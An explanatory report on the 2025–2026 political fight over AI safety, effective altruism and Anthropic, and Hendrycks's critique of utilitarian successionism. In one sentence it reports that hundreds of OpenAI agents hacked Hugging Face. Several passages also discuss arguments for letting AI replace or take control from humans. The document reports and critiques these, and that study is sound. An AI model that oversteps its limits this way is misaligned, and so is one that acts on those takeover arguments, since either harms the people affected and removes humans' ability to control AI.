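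The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case in two essays that year. In June he divided people who want to regulate AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that favoured Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are company bosses who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and free models. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win, and that the greatest danger from AI was China dominating it. In October his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and that letting those deaths happen by slowing AI was "a form of murder".

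Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would save more lives on average than it lost if the delay cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That is because about 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. This comparison didn't matter to Andreessen because he considered the idea of AI deciding to kill us a "category error". He and the effective altruists mostly disagree about how big the risk is, and much less about whether deaths from delay matter.

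His argument about bootleggers has less support, since the biggest companies mostly fought SB 1047 instead of welcoming it.

### Sacks and Anthropic

Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and Trump made David Sacks, another venture capitalist, his AI adviser. Trump had said little about AI while campaigning. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* quotes him as saying that AI was going to happen anyway, so America had to lead China, and that "we have to be very careful with it". The day after his inauguration, he announced a $500 billion investment alongside Altman.

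Trump then issued several orders to remove regulation and speed up the building of data centres. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) reports that Congress twice refused to block the states from making their own AI rules. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in December 2025 Trump tried to block them by executive order instead.

Two months before that, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, applying Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers to a single company. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic supported, spared smaller companies, which was a fair answer given the law's revenue threshold.

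In November Sacks turned to the movement's donors. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that somebody had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

Sacks was right that a few rich people fund most of this work, but that doesn't explain where the public got its opinions. Axios found that worry about AI was especially strong among young people and people nervous about getting or keeping a job, and jobs were never the main concern of EA donors. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who are not obvious allies of effective altruists, also warned about AI's effects on work and children.

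### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. Dispatches reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. They banned it and any business that used its products from government contracts. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly offered to take its place.

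Hegseth blamed effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini quote him accusing it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic's founders had close ties to the movement, but neither refusal depends on EA ideas. Surveillance is a standard concern of AI ethics, and people can want a human to decide whom a weapon kills without accepting longtermism.

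Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, permanently blocked the designation. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a CNN report on her ruling. Lin accepted that the military should have wide freedom to choose its suppliers. But she found that it had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied the company the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. She called the measures "illegal and baseless" (PBS News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

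Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington, hearing the separate case, upheld the ban on military contracts (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026)).

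The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the judges to rule. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, confirmed to reporters that 90% had moved by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Dispatches had expected the government to give up because it relied so heavily on Claude, but that forecast was wrong, at least for classified work.

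### Coxon's resignation and the September campaign

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts within two days. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

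Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him while keeping their jobs. Newport quotes two of them in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that senior employees were generally the most worried. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building AI.

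The administration answered within days. Michael was first, as Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) recounts. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes what else officials and allies said that week:

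- The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, from the account of Michael's office.
- Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".
- Sacks, by then out of government, said that EA-linked groups belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The timing suggests that Coxon's posts, and warnings from Altman and Amodei around the same time, prompted the campaign. But Sacks had already been making the same argument for almost a year.

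### Did effective altruists stage the resignation?

Ben Goertzel, a Cosmist who wants to build AGI, thinks an EA network helped Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before joining the industry and timed his departure deliberately.

Much of Goertzel's evidence is about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". 80,000 Hours had spent years advising people to join AI companies and change them from within. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which tries to show the public what the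 next few years of AI might look like.

A later and more serious allegation came from the website Pirate Wires, in a post copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety figure, to overlap with Coxon's announcement, which, if true, means someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.

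The best counterevidence is that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. This is strong evidence against the idea that he was promoting Anthropic's stock, but weaker evidence against a political plan, since a committed activist might give up the money too. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had just accused of recklessness.

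Coxon's restraint is harder to explain if this was a stunt. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also thought some of the industry's fear of OpenAI and China was excessive. Someone staging a scandal would probably have made more serious accusations. And if he had waited another two months, he could have kept his shares and spoken out just as Anthropic was going public.

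Coxon probably had EA ties before he worked on AI, and he may well have had professional help with the press. Neither shows that anyone else decided he should resign. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

### Why pick on effective altruism?

The Trump administration's stated reason for attacking effective altruism is that the movement's view of AI safety would make America fall behind China in the AI race. Nolan and Forlini say the administration also wanted to prevent regulation and protect a stock market that AI shares had pushed up.

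Competition with China is a good reason to oppose a pause that only America observes. Trump also rejected an international slowdown. Competition with China is a weaker reason for that, although such a deal would be hard to enforce. Effective altruists as a group did not want China to catch up. People with EA ties helped design President Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, while Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips.

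These reasons to oppose regulation would apply even if effective altruism had never existed. But the movement was a convenient target. Most of its members lean left, its most famous donor is in prison for fraud, and a few of its members' opinions, such as support for open borders, are easy to attack online. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

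That anxiety extends beyond effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI poses "at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity". "Moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so the poll doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. They also think hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. If so, the campaign hasn't worked, but it may not have caused the growth, because Coxon's posts were spreading at the same time.

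Critics of AI companies don't necessarily support EA ideas. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and he suspects that a quasi-religious ideology drives the companies. But he still wants them to stop building agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and he thinks stopping would cost them almost no revenue. He called a proposed boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI "a good start" and suggested that Congress might act next.

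### Money in the midterms

The argument moved into the campaign for the November 2026 congressional elections. The biggest group on the industry's side was Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single, light national framework for AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Andreessen's firm, the AI company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, whose family fund also supports the Horizon fellowships. None of these donors has an obvious commitment to effective altruism. By April the fund had $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*.

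Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety standards. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that he was far from the lead in a crowded Democratic primary until the attack boosted his campaign.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation is linked to EA through Anthropic's history, although the company also has its own interest in how AI is regulated.

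Humans First campaigns among Trump's supporters, and more than 60 of them, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which made some Trump allies suspect that it was "astroturf", a rich donors' project disguised as a popular movement. The suspicion is reasonable, but Bannon was already worried about AI. Leading the Future is no closer to being a popular movement, since its backers are a few very rich people.

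Democrats won both houses. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, later judged that the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups had done well, though AI seems to have decided few races.

### Trump changes his tone

Trump's own position was more complicated than his officials' slogans. In June, three months before he called the danger a hoax, he signed an order that, according to Dispatches, requires a 30-day security review of the most powerful models before their general release. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully, and in the same speech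 said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

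## Why do some people who fear AI extinction reject effective altruism?

Dan Hendrycks objects to effective altruism's ethics because he thinks utilitarianism could itself lead to human extinction. He organised the 2023 extinction statement at the Center for AI Safety, which EA donors partly funded, and in September 2026 he made one of the harshest attacks on the movement's ethics. Others who share his fear of AI object mainly to how close effective altruists are to the companies building it. The Trump administration, however, treated effective altruism and the fear of AI as much the same thing.

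### Would a utilitarian replace humanity with AI?

Hendrycks made his case in an essay, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The argument runs as follows:

1. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and they don't mind which species it belongs to.
2. If AIs can feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing counts as much as ours.
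3. AIs might get far more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, and there could be far more of them.
4. The most efficient way to increase total wellbeing would then be to give AIs all the resources, even if humans died out.
5. Many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, and they may one day have to choose between human survival and a future full of blissful machines.

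Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of AI. Some utilitarians might see this as "lock-in", a lasting loss of all the happiness that AIs could have had. They might then release AIs capable of taking over and accept some risk of extinction, though Hendrycks doesn't claim that they want everyone dead.

He wants the American public to regard utilitarianism in the AI industry as "a severe insider threat". He thinks that once AI can do most AI research by itself, the government might block utilitarian employees from influencing it. A government that sorted engineers by their moral philosophy would soon face First Amendment objections. Two weeks earlier, a judge had found that the Pentagon had violated that amendment.

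Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks finds it among utilitarians and also among accelerationists, who care more about intelligence and evolutionary fitness than wellbeing. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because a theory about kindness attracts more people than one about the survival of the fittest.

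### What Shulman and Bostrom wrote

Much of Hendrycks's case about utilitarian philosophers rests on one paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). The paper starts from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster is an imaginary being that gains so much from every resource that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

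Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could come close to being such monsters, and list nine ways this could happen. For example, a digital mind could copy itself very quickly, think thousands of times faster than a person, and enjoy the same pleasure repeatedly without getting bored. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary" because they think "monster" might be offensive.

Hendrycks accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom's claim that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated with super-beneficiaries than in "life as we know it". In a worse passage, which he doesn't quote, they write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a "simple utilitarian perspective" implies that we should give them everything and "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. So Hendrycks is right about where the theory leads, but Shulman and Bostrom don't endorse this conclusion. They immediately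 discuss moral views that reject it, such as the view that nobody may redistribute other people's possessions in this way.

They favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. He leaves out their estimate that, from an ordinary human perspective, this could be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Bostrom once estimated that our supercluster has 10^13 stars. If those were the resources being divided, humans would get a billion stars.

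Hendrycks's better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. Shulman and Bostrom largely agree, and say the hard part is keeping one side from trampling the other later. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the deal. That would require giving AIs the values we choose, which AI safety researchers don't yet know how to do.

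The argument from numbers also has a gap. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* notes that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who turns resources into wellbeing better than any human, but then count fast reproduction as a way of becoming one. There could be a trillion contented machines without any one of them having a stronger claim than a human. This doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, because the total wellbeing is the same, but it matters to someone who compares the claims of individuals.

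Giving up utilitarianism doesn't solve the whole problem. If digital minds had the same moral status as people, a universal basic income would have to cover them too, and they could multiply until the money ran out. They could also outvote us in a democracy. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), a blog post about a paper written with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds a similar difficulty in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. All three endorse principles that invite us to give human interests low priority, but then recommend fairly conservative reforms.

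### How common is successionism?

The AI Frontiers essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's guesses, and Hendrycks cites no survey to support them. He also treats the 10% as utilitarians, but someone can expect machines to be wiser or more honest than people without being a utilitarian.

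Most of Hendrycks's evidence about the leaders of AI companies concerns their former jobs, housemates and marriages, which is a weak guide to what they would do if human survival were at stake. His case is stronger when he quotes people's own arguments. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", because they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

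The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommended Hendrycks's essay to effective altruists as a well-informed criticism they should be able to answer. One commenter replied that the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". A utilitarian may also want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another commenter pointed out that even someone who wants AI successors to flourish needs to solve alignment first, since an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't pursue anyone's wellbeing.

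Surveys of the movement partly support both sides. Most respondents lean towards consequentialism, but in 2024 they still wanted to give over a third of the movement's resources to people alive now or soon, an odd choice for anyone who cares only about total future wellbeing. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they would let happy machines replace humans.

### Caring more about those close to us

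Hendrycks had published his own moral theory in June. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each of us should maximise

S = Σ c × w,

where w is the wellbeing of a person, animal or AI, and c is how closely connected they are to us. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everybody. Hendrycks wants something in between. He pictures a person's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories and values. Your connectedness to somebody is the share of your collection that they carry, and people who carry the same piece split the credit for it.

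Suppose Anna's identity has just three pieces, all equally important: a private memory, a memory that only she and her husband have, and a language that a million people speak, including the two of them. The weights are then:

- Anna: (1 + 1/2 + 1/1,000,000) ÷ 3, or about 0.5
- Her husband: (1/2 + 1/1,000,000) ÷ 3, or about 0.17
- Each stranger who speaks the language: (1/1,000,000) ÷ 3, or about 0.0000003

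Her husband's wellbeing matters a third as much to her as her own, and a stranger's matters about 1.5 million times less than her own.

Adding a hundred trillion barely happy AIs that speak the language would make things worse, because they would take weight away from happier people. They can only split the credit for the language, so however many there are, together they never count for more than a third of the total. This is how Hendrycks avoids the conclusion that enough machines would outweigh humanity.

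The formula handles numbers better than it handles intensity of happiness. In Anna's case, a world of only the AIs would score higher than a world of only the humans if each AI were more than three times as happy as the humans. Hendrycks would say that real AIs of this sort would share almost nothing with us, and he wants to filter out traits that everybody has. But he also imagines machines whose pleasure is thousands of times more intense than ours, so even a small remaining connection could justify replacing us.

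A more common objection is that the theory could excuse prejudice. A blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, argues that similarity has no moral importance in itself, and that Hendrycks would have us care slightly more about people of our own race. Hendrycks answers that common traits such as race give only "negligible reasons for rational concern", but the post argues that they should give none. His answer is weakest when Anna must choose between two strangers. Nearly all of a stranger's moral weight comes from negligible traits, so a negligible difference could decide which one she saves.

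The post also criticises Hendrycks's estimates of how much different people should matter to us, which imply that you count about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. One meal for you would then outweigh about 250 similar meals for each of India's 1.4 billion people. According to a comment on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, the estimates give the family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but they are far from the common-sense morality he says the theory tracks.

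Shulman and Bostrom anticipated this sort of theory, noting that if we may favour members of our own communities, we may have to favour AIs that work as our advisers and assistants over people on the other side of the world. Hendrycks partly welcomes this. He wants AIs to build long, private histories with particular people, so that the AIs protect those people as part of themselves.

Rejecting impartiality has other drawbacks. As a commenter on the forum post noted, impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they too would have disliked. People who don't want machines to replace us can keep impartiality and add a rule against killing or dispossessing people for the greater good. MacAskill and Pummer's definition of effective altruism already includes such a constraint, though the survey evidence suggests that many members aren't strongly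 committed to it.

### Is the movement too close to AI companies?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) appeared the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. It argued that the movement had also become too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. The share pledges lend some support to the claim about industry ties, since many EA causes now stand to gain when Anthropic's value rises. People in the movement have still criticised the company, some while working there, but the movement will find it hard to campaign against an industry in which so many of its members have built their careers.

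Pause campaigners had complained about this for years. In 2023 Holly Elmore of PauseAI wrote that many EA institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could reduce their influence with the AI companies. That may be true of some funders, but others may have doubted that protests work. At least one of the movement's donors, Jaan Tallinn, does include speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities.

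Evan Gaensbauer wrote on the EA Forum that effective altruists had "direly underestimated the public" and that groups like PauseAI had not. Polls from 2026 support him, showing that most Americans had come to see AI as a danger and that many worried more about jobs than about the superintelligence arguments EA donors had spent years funding.

### Should worried researchers leave?

For years, 80,000 Hours advised people who feared AI to consider working at the companies that build it. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio gave researchers the opposite advice in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it could conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing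 work he loved. He asked readers to consider honestly whether they wanted to contribute to something that might be leading humanity to disaster.

Bengio also quoted Coxon's account of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. If that is typical, many people who stay to have influence aren't using it. Bengio has an interest here, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

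Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and he thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. But he was going to METR, which has hired several people from EA organisations, so someone can leave an AI company and still work with people from the movement.

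The first argument for staying at an AI company is that employees have far more information and resources than the public, as Bengio concedes. If everyone who worries about extinction resigned, the companies could replace them with people who worry less, and would probably still train the next model. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon publicly and kept their jobs at Anthropic, so people who stay can still speak out. Outside critics also need insiders, and people listened to Coxon and Benton partly because they had worked there.

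The right choice probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon makes models more capable, so leaving ends a direct contribution to the race. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may do more good by staying, if the results can delay a release. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It held back a chatbot in 2022, but in 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short.

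### Fear without utilitarianism

When Bengio explains why he changed his life's work, he mentions his children and grandchildren, not the trillions of people who might live in the future. Hendrycks fears extinction and regards utilitarianism as one of its possible causes. Adelstein, whom Hendrycks calls a utilitarian, would hand control to the right sort of AI. So we can't reliably infer people's moral theories from their fear of extinction, or infer from those theories whether they want humans to stay in charge. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) accordingly describes a range of competing factions instead of two opposing sides.

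The gap may widen, because some people who work on AI safety are dropping the EA label while *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to expand beyond traditional AI safety into neglected subjects such as the welfare of AIs and the concentration of human power. Somebody ought to work on AI welfare if AIs can suffer, but this expansion would give Hendrycks more reason to ask what effective altruists would do if the interests of AIs and humans conflicted.
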